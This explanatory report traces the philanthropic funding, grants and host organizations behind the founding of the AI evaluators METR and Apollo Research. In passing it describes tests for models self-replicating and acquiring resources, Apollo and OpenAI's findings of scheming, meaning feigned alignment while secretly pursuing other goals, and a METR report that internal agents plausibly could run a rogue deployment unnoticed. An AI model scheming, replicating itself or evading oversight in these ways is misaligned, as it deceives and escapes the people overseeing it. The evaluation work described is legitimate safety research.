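# Philanthropic funding and the founding of METR and Apollo Research

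## What third-party AI evaluators are, and how new nonprofits get funded

METR and Apollo Research test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, but are not part of the companies that build the models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began in 2022 as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. Apollo announced itself in May 2023 under the legal umbrella of another charity, Rethink Priorities. Both groups started on money from a few donors. A recurring question in their early history is how much they depended on those donors, and whether the founders would have gone ahead without them.

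### What an evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations covered here deal mainly with severe risks. Researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

In 2023, ARC Evals (renamed METR that December) wanted to know whether a model could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. One small part of this was installing the best available open-source language model on a server. The model being tested could run code on a remote machine, read the results and control a web browser. The researchers gave it a prompt that described the task and these tools, then asked for its next action. If the action was safe and legal, they carried it out, gave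 the model the output and asked for another. If the action could do harm in the real world, they simulated the result. For example, when the model wrote an email, a researcher received it instead of the addressee and made up a reply. When the model got stuck, they adjusted the prompt to see whether a small change would let it continue.

The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. ARC Evals had not yet given any model extra training to fix its shortcomings, so it warned that these failures were weaker evidence than they looked. The finding is also out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal models at four large developers, which concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

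Machine-learning researchers have long used benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of questions. In a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained how her group's evaluations differ. The group starts with a scenario in which something goes badly wrong, works out what a model would have to do in it, and only then writes tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. The resulting test procedure includes practice tasks, which testers use to first fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The procedure is easy to get wrong because a model, like a person, can fail a task for reasons that reveal little about its ability. An Anthropic engineer once scored zero on a METR task after spending all the time on an ambitious approach that did not work out.

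Apollo works more on what models tend to do. Apollo and OpenAI built tests for "scheming", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The two organizations found behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models.

### Why an outsider would run one

A third-party AI evaluator is an organization that evaluates AI models and is not part of the company that built them. AI companies also run their own evaluations, and they already have the model, the computers and the staff. One argument for outside evaluators, according to NPR's reporting, is that they bring specialist knowledge and think of different ways to probe a system. The other is that a company that wants to sell a model has reasons to find it safe. ARC Evals said in 2023 that the decision to build or release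 a model that carries a significant risk of global catastrophe cannot rest with its developer alone.

METR and Apollo can see an unreleased model only if its owner agrees to show it to them. According to NPR, no law requires developers to submit to third-party evaluation, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it. Supporters of such evaluation compare AI with older industries that now have independent checks. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), which describes joint work by METR and the policy institute RAND, cites aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites clinical trials. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because drug companies run their trials under rules that the US Food and Drug Administration can enforce.

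AI companies can give evaluators little time to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, independent work often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Apollo has since named to its board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

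### What an evaluator needs before it can begin

Donors can fund only part of what a new evaluator needs, most obviously salaries. The people who can write a good test of whether a model could do machine-learning research are largely the people AI companies want to hire. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR's recruiting depended to some degree on its fundraising, given how fast pay at those companies was rising.

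Computing also costs money. Barnes told Filan that the most realistic kind of test might be a single task that takes a model several weeks and uses thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of running time. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts in-kind support (help other than money) from them in the form of "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models.

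Access to unreleased models is harder to get, because donors don't own any. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots in which the companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits. A group also has to be a legal entity before it can sign contracts, hire staff or receive tax-deductible donations, and getting charitable status can take months.

Evaluators also need credibility. A company will show an unreleased model only to people it trusts to be competent and keep secrets, and that trust often comes from having worked in the same places. Barnes, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. A new group needs credibility to get access, but it earns credibility mostly by publishing good evaluations, which require access. Early funding pays staff while they work to establish both. This can take a long time, and a year and a half after its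 launch, Apollo Research (2024) reported that its leaders still spent a lot of their time on fundraising.

### METR and Apollo

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and she set up ARC Evals the same year. (TIME describes her as founding it alone, but Filan introduced her as a co-founder.) The project became a separate nonprofit called METR in December 2023 and had 20 employees by March 2024. It first tested whether a model could copy itself and spread. Its later tests cover more broadly what an AI agent can do on a computer without supervision, and whether anyone would catch an agent that acted against its developer's wishes.

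Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and is its chief executive. From the start, the group focused on deception, which it defined at its launch as a model seeming aligned while being misaligned and concealing this from the people overseeing it. In Apollo's first year, the UK government's AI Safety Institute contracted it to develop deception evaluations, and Apollo tested an OpenAI service for customizing models before OpenAI released the service. Apollo also has a team that advises governments.

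Most of the dates below come from METR's *Updates* and Apollo Research's *Our blog*.

- Summer 2022: Barnes leaves OpenAI and starts ARC Evals.
- 17 March 2023: ARC publishes an account of its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, a date that METR's *Research* gives.
- 29 May 2023: Apollo announces itself.
- 19 September 2023: ARC Evals announces that it will leave ARC.
- 4 December 2023: ARC Evals becomes METR.
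- 2024: Apollo tests OpenAI's o1 model before its public release, as Apollo Research's *About Apollo* records.
- 9 October 2024: METR announces support through the Audacious Project.
- 17 September 2025: OpenAI and Apollo publish their joint work on scheming.
- 20 January 2026: Apollo leaves its host and becomes a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose.
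- October 2026: Anthropic gives six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with Apollo, METR and two other evaluators to work inside the company, an event the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examines in detail.

### The funders, and the forms their money took

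Five funders come up repeatedly. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists its grant to Apollo as startup funding under its program on risks from advanced AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune helping to build Skype. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on large-scale risks from technology. Longview Philanthropy investigates charities for donors and runs pooled funds. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* reports that Longview recommended a grant to ARC Evals from one of these funds. The Audacious Project brings together big philanthropists,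 including MacKenzie Scott and the Gates and Skoll foundations, to back a new set of projects each year. It is housed at TED, the conference nonprofit, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

A new group is rarely an established charity when it receives such money. In incubation, a project starts inside an existing organization that supplies staff, legal status and reputation until the project can operate independently, as ARC did for METR. Fiscal sponsorship is a narrower arrangement in which an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status, as Rethink Priorities did for Apollo. The two overlap because a sponsor may also help with hiring or lend its reputation, and the term "host organization" covers both incubators and sponsors.

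General support is a grant the recipient may spend on any of its work, while a project grant is for a named project. METR's *Why donate?* describes gifts made to it through the donation site every.org as unrestricted, so they are general support. The distinction is less clear when an incubator hosts a project, because a donor who gives the incubator general support may be paying for the project even though its name doesn't appear in the grant.

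### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether METR or Apollo would have existed anyway is usually asking several questions at once: whether any such group would have formed at all, when it would have formed, how large it would have become, and whether it would have been a charity, a company, a government team, or a department that stayed inside its host organization. An evaluator's size mostly means how many people it can employ, and Apollo Research wrote at its launch that it would hire once it had closed its funding gap. The same questions apply to a founder as to a grant. If Barnes had stayed at OpenAI, somebody else might have started a similar group two years later, as a business.

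A grant can affect when a group opens without affecting whether it opens. Suppose three engineers want to start an evaluation group in January but cannot afford to go without pay. Funder A offers them a year's salaries immediately. Funder B likes the plan just as much but makes its decisions in October. With A's grant, the group opens in January. Without it, the engineers keep their jobs, apply to B and open in October. A's grant therefore lets the group open nine months earlier, but the group would have formed anyway. If B would have paid for only two of the three engineers, A's grant also affects the group's size.

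ARC Evals was less than a year old when ARC reported on its tests of GPT-4, so a nine-month delay would probably have kept it from examining the model before release.

### One funder or a pool

A group depends on one funder if it would fail without that funder's money and nobody else would step in. It depends on a pool of funders if another member would replace any one that dropped out, but the group would fail if the whole pool disappeared. A group that depends on a pool needs philanthropy but doesn't need any particular philanthropist.

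How safe a pool of funders is depends on how independently its members decide. In the example of the three engineers, suppose funder B has a 60 percent chance of saying yes and another funder, C, has a 50 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. The group then has an 80 percent chance of existing without A, and A's grant adds 20 points. But suppose C trusts B's judgment and never backs anything B has turned down. Even if each is still as likely to say yes as before, the group's chance of existing without A falls to B's 60 percent, and A's grant adds 40 points.

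A list of donors is therefore a poor guide to how much a group depended on any one of them. Donor B may be missing only because donor A had already paid, and might have given otherwise. Several names may also represent fewer independent decisions than they seem to. Tallinn, for example, is the chief donor behind SFF's recommendations and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. A substitute donor also has to be available when the money is needed. The Audacious Project's donors include several with no special tie to AI safety, but they supported METR two years after Barnes had started, so their support helps explain the group's scale but is no evidence that similar donors would have funded it in 2022.

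## What the published grants to METR and Apollo show

By mid-2024, funders had published about $12 million in grants to ARC and Apollo. About $7.2 million went to ARC, METR's host organization until December 2023, and about $4.9 million went to Apollo. Slightly less than half of the ARC money was designated for ARC Evals by name.

Open Philanthropy lists its grants in a public database. Tuna and Moskovitz pay for many of them through the foundation Good Ventures, which also publishes award dates. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* dates Apollo's second grant to May 2024. SFF publishes a list after each round of grants. Its lists for the relevant period are *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022), *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) and a list for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

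The two remaining funders in the table are smaller. Manifund is a website where "regrantors", people with a budget to give away, choose projects in public. Manifund's *Apollo Research* shows individual donations to the group. Longview recommended its grant to ARC Evals from the Longtermism Fund, a pooled fund that had raised just over $750,000 from 598 donors by the summer of 2023, according to Giving What We Can.

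| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | ARC | General support |
| Second half of 2022 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,179,000 | ARC | General support |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years | ARC | General support |
| April 2023 | Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,247,000 | ARC | General support of ARC Evals |
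| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | Apollo | Startup costs |
| July 2023 | Regrantors on Manifund | $310,249 | Apollo | Expanding its research |
| August 2023 | Longtermism Fund, as reported by Giving What We Can | $220,000 | ARC | ARC Evals, mainly staff |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two related channels | $882,500 | Apollo, no charity named | General support |
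| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Donors on Manifund | $19,160 | Apollo | Expanding its research |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 | Apollo | General support |

ARC was the legal recipient of every grant on METR's side, including the two that named ARC Evals. ARC could spend the three general grants on evaluations or on its older theoretical research. When Open Philanthropy made its November 2022 grant, it described only the theoretical research, although Barnes had started ARC Evals a few months before.

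Tallinn gave Apollo $882,500 in three sums: $490,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $277,169 through Lightspeed Grants (a program with its own panel), and $115,331 through Survival and Flourishing .Com. SFF entered "N/A" in the column where it usually names the receiving charity, even though Rethink Priorities was Apollo's fiscal sponsor.

The table also leaves out money that went to an Apollo founder before the group existed. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* records a $30,103 stipend, awarded in July 2022, for nine months of independent safety research alongside his PhD. If the stipend began at once, it ended about two months before Apollo announced itself.

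### How SFF turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Six people took part as recommenders in the first round of 2023. Three of them, Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo, let SFF publish their names. Kokotajlo has since joined Apollo's board.

1. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function. This is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant would already have. The estimate usually falls as the sum rises.
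2. Each funder sets similar functions for the recommenders, which express how much the funder values letting each of them direct more of the money.
3. An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn. At each turn, it recommends some money for the applications on which that recommender places the highest value.
4. The recommenders discuss the result, voting on which topics to take first, and revise their estimates. They can keep doing this until the end of the last meeting.
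5. The funders make final adjustments and decide what they intend to give.

One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a group funded. Suppose three recommenders can each direct $300,000 in portions of $100,000, and only two groups have applied. The first recommender loves group X and scores its three portions at 10, 9 and 8. The other two think X is worthless. All three like group Y moderately and score its first portion at 6, with lower scores after that. The algorithm uses all of the first recommender's turns on X, so X gets $300,000, a third of the money. If the recommenders had averaged their scores instead, X's first portion would have scored only 3.3, compared with 6 for Y's.

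SFF designed its system to produce this result. The system favors projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund, and SFF warns readers not to treat the list as the group's average opinion.

A single enthusiastic recommender could therefore have won ARC Evals some money, but probably not $3,247,000. That was the largest grant in a round that came to about $20.7 million. An even split among six recommenders would give each about $3.5 million to direct, so one person would have had to spend nearly all of it on ARC Evals. This is possible, especially since the funders could let one recommender direct more than an even share or increase a grant themselves at the end. More likely, several recommenders rated ARC Evals highly, in which case a somewhat different panel would probably have supported the group too.

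### Who paid the $3,247,000

SFF published one figure for the two funders together. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also lists the ARC Evals team in its *2023 Grants*, without an amount. This entry is almost certainly FLI's part of the same grant rather than a second one. SFF's second round of 2023 gives each funder's share, and in that round FLI supported AI Impacts, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab. All four are on FLI's own list, so the list evidently includes grants that FLI made through SFF.

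Tax records give a way to estimate the split. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of ARC's tax data, shows $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge for "General Support of Arc Evals Team". SFF's wording is nearly the same. Founders Pledge is a charity whose work includes passing on money from donors.

Tallinn appears to have paid many of his SFF grants through Founders Pledge. According to Kindora's *Founders Pledge*, the charity gave ARC $2.179 million for general support, the same sum as Tallinn's 2022 grant. It also gave the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) $1.922 million for "Lightcone infrastructure and coordination". That figure matches SFF's lists to the nearest thousand dollars. The first round of 2023 awarded $1,733,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, a CFAR project. The second awarded Lightcone $410,000, of which it had already received $250,000, and gave $29,000 to CFAR's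 Coordination Project. That left $1,733,000 + $160,000 + $29,000, or $1,922,000, to pay.

If the $1,846,000 was Tallinn's whole share of the ARC Evals grant, FLI paid the remaining $1,401,000, which makes the split 57 percent Tallinn and 43 percent FLI. FLI's figure is less certain because it is calculated by subtraction. It would be too high if Tallinn paid part of his share through someone else, or if FLI gave less than SFF announced.

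The decisions behind the two shares were not fully independent, because Tallinn co-founded FLI and both funders used the same six recommenders. But in the next round FLI gave nothing to Apollo, which Tallinn supported, so FLI might still have paid its share to ARC Evals if Tallinn had refused to fund it.

### How concentrated METR's early funding was

The answer depends mostly on how much of ARC's general support one counts. The percentages below use the estimated split between Tallinn and FLI.

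| Grants counted | Total | Through SFF | Tallinn | FLI | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for ARC Evals by name | $3,467,000 | 94% | 53% | 40% | 0% |
| Those, plus Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC | $4,982,000 | 65% | 37% | 28% | 30% |
| Those, plus Tallinn's 2022 grant to ARC | $7,161,000 | 76% | 56% | 20% | 21% |

The SFF grant accounts for 94 percent of the money in the two grants that name ARC Evals. SFF's share falls to 65 percent if everything Open Philanthropy gave ARC is added, but that figure includes Open Philanthropy's general support and leaves out Tallinn's, which was larger. With Tallinn's 2022 grant also included, 76 percent of the published money came through SFF.

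The first row assumes that ARC Evals got none of ARC's general support, and the last assumes it got all of that support. Both are extremes, since ARC was also paying for theoretical research. Tallinn is the largest donor in all three rows, and his share exceeds half in the first and last. The Longtermism Fund, the only funder on METR's side that had hundreds of donors, supplied 3 to 6 percent.

These percentages are better evidence about how ARC Evals grew than about how it started. ARC published its account of testing GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023. SFF announced its grant about six weeks later. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023) shared the list as news on 30 April. SFF sometimes pays applicants in advance through "speculation grants", which it marks on its lists, but it shows none for ARC Evals. The Longtermism Fund's grant followed in August. So neither of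 the grants that named ARC Evals paid for the work that first made it known.

That work must have relied on ARC's general funds. Tallinn's $2,179,000 may have been part of those funds, but nothing in SFF's list connects it to evaluations. It was for general support of a nonprofit that already had another research program.

### Checking the grants against ARC's tax returns

US charities report their income and spending each year to the tax authorities on Form 990. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* has only one return for METR, from 2024. The income and spending from METR's first two years, 2022 and 2023, are in ARC's returns, which combine the figures for ARC Evals with those for ARC's theoretical research.

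The 2022 figures below come from Give Freely and Intellispect, which republish charities' tax data, and the 2023 figures come from Cause IQ. The last figure is calculated as ARC's net assets at the end of 2022 plus its 2023 income, minus its 2023 spending.

| ARC as a whole | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $4,466,022 | $10,043,597 |
| Spending | about $1.4 million | $6,272,135 |
| Employees | 8 | 28 |
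| Net assets at the end of the year | $3,363,150 | about $7.1 million |

Starting ARC Evals cost much less than expanding it. All of ARC spent about $1.4 million in 2022, so the evaluation project's first few months cost less than that, and a donor of moderate wealth could have paid for them. ARC's spending more than quadrupled in 2023, and its staff rose from 8 to 28. Its theoretical program hired only two people that year, so most of the growth was probably in evaluations.

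The returns also show that the published grants are incomplete. ARC took in about $14.5 million over the two years, and the five published grants add up to $7.2 million, about half of that. Combining the two years avoids most of the uncertainty about when each payment arrived. For example, Open Philanthropy awarded its $1.25 million grant in November 2022, but Good Ventures reported it for 2023, according to Granted AI.

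The published grants are least informative about 2022, when ARC Evals began. Even if all of Tallinn's $2,179,000 arrived by the end of December, they don't account for about $2 million of ARC's income that year. Some of that may be a grant that ARC received from the charitable arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later returned. If Tallinn's money arrived in 2023, only $265,000 of ARC's 2022 income has a known source.

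At least one of the unpublished gifts was larger than either of Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC. Cause IQ lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA for "General Nonprofit Support". This charity was also the legal home of several other projects, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes its own grants. The money could have come from one of those projects or from an individual who gave through the charity.

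Judging roughly from the returns, ARC could have paid its bills through 2023 without the two SFF grants. It had net assets of about $7.1 million at the end of that year, and the grants came to $5.4 million. Without them, and with everything else the same, ARC would still have had about $1.7 million, assuming that all of the SFF money had arrived by then.

But ARC is unlikely to have done everything else the same without SFF's money. At its average rate of spending in 2023, $1.7 million would have lasted a little over three months. A nonprofit with so little in reserve would probably not have hired so many people, and ARC Evals was about to become a separate organization that needed its own reserves. According to Grantable, ARC made a single grant in 2024, for $4.5 million, which was probably the transfer of METR's remaining funds to the new nonprofit. Without SFF's money, ARC Evals would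 most likely still have started, but it would have grown more slowly and become independent later.

### Apollo's first-year gap

When Apollo announced itself on 29 May 2023, it said it had enough starter funding to begin but was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,535,480 has an award date of June. The similar amounts suggest that the grant was a response to the announcement, though Open Philanthropy could have promised the money weeks before it recorded the award. In that case, the starter funding may already have included the grant.

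Apollo said on Manifund that summer that it had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 in speculation grants from SFF and less than $200,000 from a few other funders, so at most about $700,000 came from sources other than Open Philanthropy. The combined funding was enough to keep the existing team going for about a year, but not to hire as many people as Apollo wanted.

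If the starter funding did not include Open Philanthropy's money, Apollo launched with no more than $700,000 and needed about $2.1 million for the year. The June grant would have closed the gap, which is consistent with Apollo's later statement that it could pay its existing team for a year.

If the starter funding did include it, Apollo launched with about $2.1 million, wanted about $3.5 million, and was still $1.4 million short when it wrote on Manifund. This also makes sense, because Apollo was asking for money to hire more people. It budgeted about $200,000 a year for each employee, including computing and office costs, so $1.4 million would have paid for seven people for a year.

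The grant amounts don't show which account is right. Apollo launched with eight people, who would have cost about $1.6 million a year. If the first account is right, they went public with at most five months' money, which would be good evidence that they meant to start with or without Open Philanthropy. If the second is right, they already had at least a year's costs for those eight people covered when they announced the group, and nobody can tell from the grants whether they would have gone ahead without that money.

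Open Philanthropy supplied 56 percent of the $2.7 million in published grants that Apollo received before its second award from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn supplied 32 percent and Manifund's donors 12 percent. The grants from Tallinn and Manifund's donors came to $1.2 million, enough to pay the original eight people for about nine months. Apollo could have existed on that without Open Philanthropy's June grant, at least for a while, but some of the money arrived only later in the year.

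Apollo became more dependent on Open Philanthropy over time. Open Philanthropy granted it $2,178,700 in May 2024, 11 months after its first grant and about when Apollo had expected the money for its original team to run out. Including that grant raises Open Philanthropy's share of the published total to 75 percent and lowers Tallinn's to 18 percent and Manifund's to 7 percent.

A lack of money also limited Apollo's size from the beginning. In 2023 it thought it could spend $5 million to $7 million productively in its first year, at least about twice what it received in published grants. Apollo wrote on Manifund that Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had started with $10 million and received the same again a year later. Apollo was asking for donations, so it had a reason to choose a well-funded comparison, but the example does show that philanthropists had paid for a much larger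 launch in the same field.

### Refusals and replacements

SFF and Open Philanthropy publish only the applications that succeeded, though a refusal would often be more informative. Open Philanthropy, for example, published no grant to ARC Evals by name in this period. It may have turned down a request, Barnes may never have made one, or Open Philanthropy may have been willing to fund the group but seen no need after SFF's grant. Its list of grants doesn't show which of these happened.

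Several months after SFF's announcement, Giving What We Can reported that ARC Evals needed millions of dollars for its plans over the next 18 months. Longview expected its $220,000 grant to pay mainly for staff and possibly for computing, depending on how much ARC Evals raised elsewhere. So even a grant with a stated purpose can pay for different things depending on how much other donors give.

Apollo wrote on Manifund that several funders had assumed someone else had already filled its whole funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. If Apollo was right, the published grants understate how many donors would have helped, since some might have given if they had known that the larger funders were refusing. A group can also end up with no funding if every donor waits for another to give.

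Manifund's $310,249 grant to Apollo is a clearer case of funding that had possible substitutes. Many of Manifund's regrantors were independently interested in Apollo, according to Manifund, and three of them, Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, agreed to fund it together. If one had dropped out, another regrantor could perhaps have covered part of the grant. But the grant was the largest Manifund had made up to then, so its regrantors could hardly have replaced Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million as well.

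SFF built this kind of adjustment into its procedure. In the second half of 2023, it waited for Lightspeed's decisions and took them into account in its own round, to avoid giving too much to groups that had applied to both. If Lightspeed had turned Apollo down, an extra dollar would have been worth more to Apollo, and SFF's recommenders might have made up some of the missing $277,169. Lightspeed and SFF had different recommenders, so Apollo had two chances to persuade a panel, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both.

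## What the host organizations provided

Neither METR nor Apollo began as a legal entity, so anyone who wanted to give them money, work for them or sign a contract with them had to deal with another charity. ARC hosted METR for roughly a year and a half, and Rethink Priorities hosted Apollo for nearly 32 months. ARC was a small research group that took in a new employee's project, while Rethink Priorities hosted Apollo as a paid service.

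### ARC Evals inside ARC

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in 2021 to study the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. ARC's researchers mostly worked through ideas on paper instead of running experiments. ARC's website says this lets them consider many ideas quickly, though they may miss solutions that depend on the structure of realistic models. ARC expected to stick to theory until it became pessimistic about the approach or grew large enough to branch out. It thought it might later collaborate with AI companies and work on policy for how they deploy models, so an evaluation project fitted its long-term plans.

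ARC hired Barnes in 2022. She ran the evaluation project and reported to Christiano, who advised the project along with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. ARC Evals described itself as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work. At first it relied heavily on temporary help: two full-time remote contractors, a few part-time ones, three summer fellows from a training program for AI safety researchers, and an intern who built web tools. The contractors used software to rate several next actions a model had proposed for a task, and they added better ones of their own.

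ARC's charitable status let ARC Evals receive tax-deductible gifts and hire staff without first setting up its own charity. It also helped with hiring from abroad, as ARC Evals told foreign applicants that ARC, as a nonprofit, was exempt from the annual lottery for H-1B work visas. ARC handled payroll and tax returns, but it had only eight employees at the end of 2022, so it can't have had many administrative staff to share.

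### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

ARC's reputation may have been more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both let ARC Evals test their models before the project was a year old. In March 2023, OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in the model's system card, a 60-page document on its safety. This made a little-known outside group part of the public safety case for the most prominent AI model at the time.

The tests were quite limited. OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular purpose), so the researchers couldn't check whether fine-tuning would have made it much better at the tasks. ARC Evals wrote that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model and was still learning how best to coordinate with AI companies.

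The companies gave access to a team that had no finished evaluation to show them, so they must have been relying on what they knew of the people. Christiano's standing is one explanation, but Barnes had credentials too. According to Filan, she had evaluated cutting-edge models at OpenAI and DeepMind and tested "debate", a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, so both she and Christiano probably had old colleagues there as well. Because their careers overlapped so much, the access is weak evidence about which of them the companies trusted.

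Hosting probably made the decision somewhat easier for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were dealing with ARC rather than a new and unknown charity. Christiano could also have lent his reputation to an independent charity by advising it, as Karnofsky advised ARC Evals from another organization, but the charity itself would still have been unknown. The report on the tests used the host's name too, and METR still lists it as "Update on ARC's recent eval efforts".

 

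### Leaving ARC

On 19 September 2023, ARC Evals announced that it planned to leave ARC in the coming months. It took the name METR on 4 December. METR calls the move the end of an "incubation period", which suggests that both sides saw the stay at ARC as temporary, at least by then.

The circumstances suggest why ARC Evals separated from ARC. The two groups shared little work, and most of ARC's growth in 2023 was probably on the evaluation side. ARC Evals was also considering whether to set voluntary safety standards and certify the companies that met them, and a certifier is easier to trust if it has its own name and board.

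In an early job advertisement at ARC, Barnes wrote that the project wanted to create measurements that AI companies could base commitments on. For example, a company might promise that once a model reached a certain capability level, it would not train a larger one until it had met a certain standard of alignment. A week after announcing its departure from ARC, ARC Evals published a description of "Responsible Scaling Policies", which are commitments of this kind. By the time it left, ARC Evals had a policy proposal, two well-known partners and its own money, so it needed a host much less than it had in 2022.

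### Offices and recruits from Redwood

ARC Evals also got help from Redwood Research, which was neither its host nor one of its grantmakers. In reply to an article that criticized Redwood, Barnes said that ARC Evals had used desks at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood then ran, and that not having to find an office was very useful while the team was getting started.

The recruits probably mattered more. Redwood ran training courses called MLAB and REMIX, and Barnes said her largest single source of hires was people who had taken these courses or had applied to or worked at Redwood. At the time of her comment, three employees and two people on work trials had come to ARC Evals this way, which was a lot for such a small team.

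Barnes wrote that she was not really impartial because she was socially very close to Redwood. Still, she would have known where her own employees came from, and in the same comment she criticized Redwood's management and called some of its problems unforced errors.

ARC Evals could have rented an office with a slightly larger grant, but replacing the recruits would have been harder. Although some would presumably have applied anyway, the courses had already trained them and shown who was good. ARC Evals otherwise had to assess applicants itself, with several hours of paid test tasks for each serious applicant and then a three-month trial.

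### How Apollo worked under Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities is a research organization that began in 2018 and grew to nearly 50 full-time staff in four years. In 2022, it decided to offer its administrative skills to other groups through a Special Projects program. It incubated some projects that its own staff had started. It also sponsored outside projects, including Apollo, for a fee.

The arrangement resembles what US lawyers call Model A sponsorship, in which the project is legally part of the sponsor. The steps below combine Rethink Priorities' terms with the general account of Model A in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*.

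1. The donor pays Rethink Priorities and marks the gift for Apollo. Apollo Research asked donors to send an email with the words "funds for Apollo Research". Partner charities made it possible for some donors in Britain, Germany and Canada to get tax relief, as American donors could.
2. Rethink Priorities assigns the whole gift to Apollo. Under Model A, a sponsor keeps such money in a restricted fund, which it may spend only on the project's charitable purpose.
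3. The sponsor takes its fee by moving money from the restricted fund to its general fund. This would explain how Apollo could promise donors that it would get 100 percent of a gift even though its sponsor charged a fee.
4. Rethink Priorities employs the project's staff through its American or British legal entity. In other countries, it uses an employer of record, a company that formally employs people on another organization's behalf.
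5. Rethink Priorities handles the project's contracts, invoices, purchases and taxes.
6. The sponsor bears the legal risk. If the project can't pay a bill, the creditor will normally sue the sponsor. If the project breaks the rules for charities, the sponsor can lose its own charitable status.

Fees for new projects now typically start at 14 percent, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. Apollo joined in 2023 and may have paid a different rate, since sponsors then often charged 6 to 10 percent, plus extra for operational support. The fee on Open Philanthropy's first grant of $1,535,480 would have been about $92,000 at 6 percent and about $215,000 at 14 percent, the latter slightly more than Apollo budgeted for one employee for a year.

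Rethink Priorities wrote in 2023 that the founders of sponsored projects keep their autonomy and decision-making authority. That autonomy must have limits, because a sponsor that is liable for a project has to be able to stop it from doing something illegal or reckless. Sponsors also commonly set rules on hiring, spending and travel, and a project may have to negotiate when and how it leaves.

The arrangement also makes Apollo's early finances harder to study. A Model A sponsor files one tax return for itself and all its projects, and it does not have to report which project a gift was for, which can give large donors some anonymity. ARC's returns combined only two main programs, while Rethink Priorities sponsored seven outside projects in 2023.

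### How hard it was to get a sponsor

Rethink Priorities took on few of the groups that approached it. The earlier figures below come from a 2024 version of its *Special Projects*, and the later ones from the current version.

| Totals since 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest in sponsorship | 66 | 195 |
| Projects supported | 11 | 15 |
| Projects' direct costs | $5.1 million | $19.7 million |
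| Staff taken on for projects | 71 | 114 |
| Successful visa applications | 20 | 32 |

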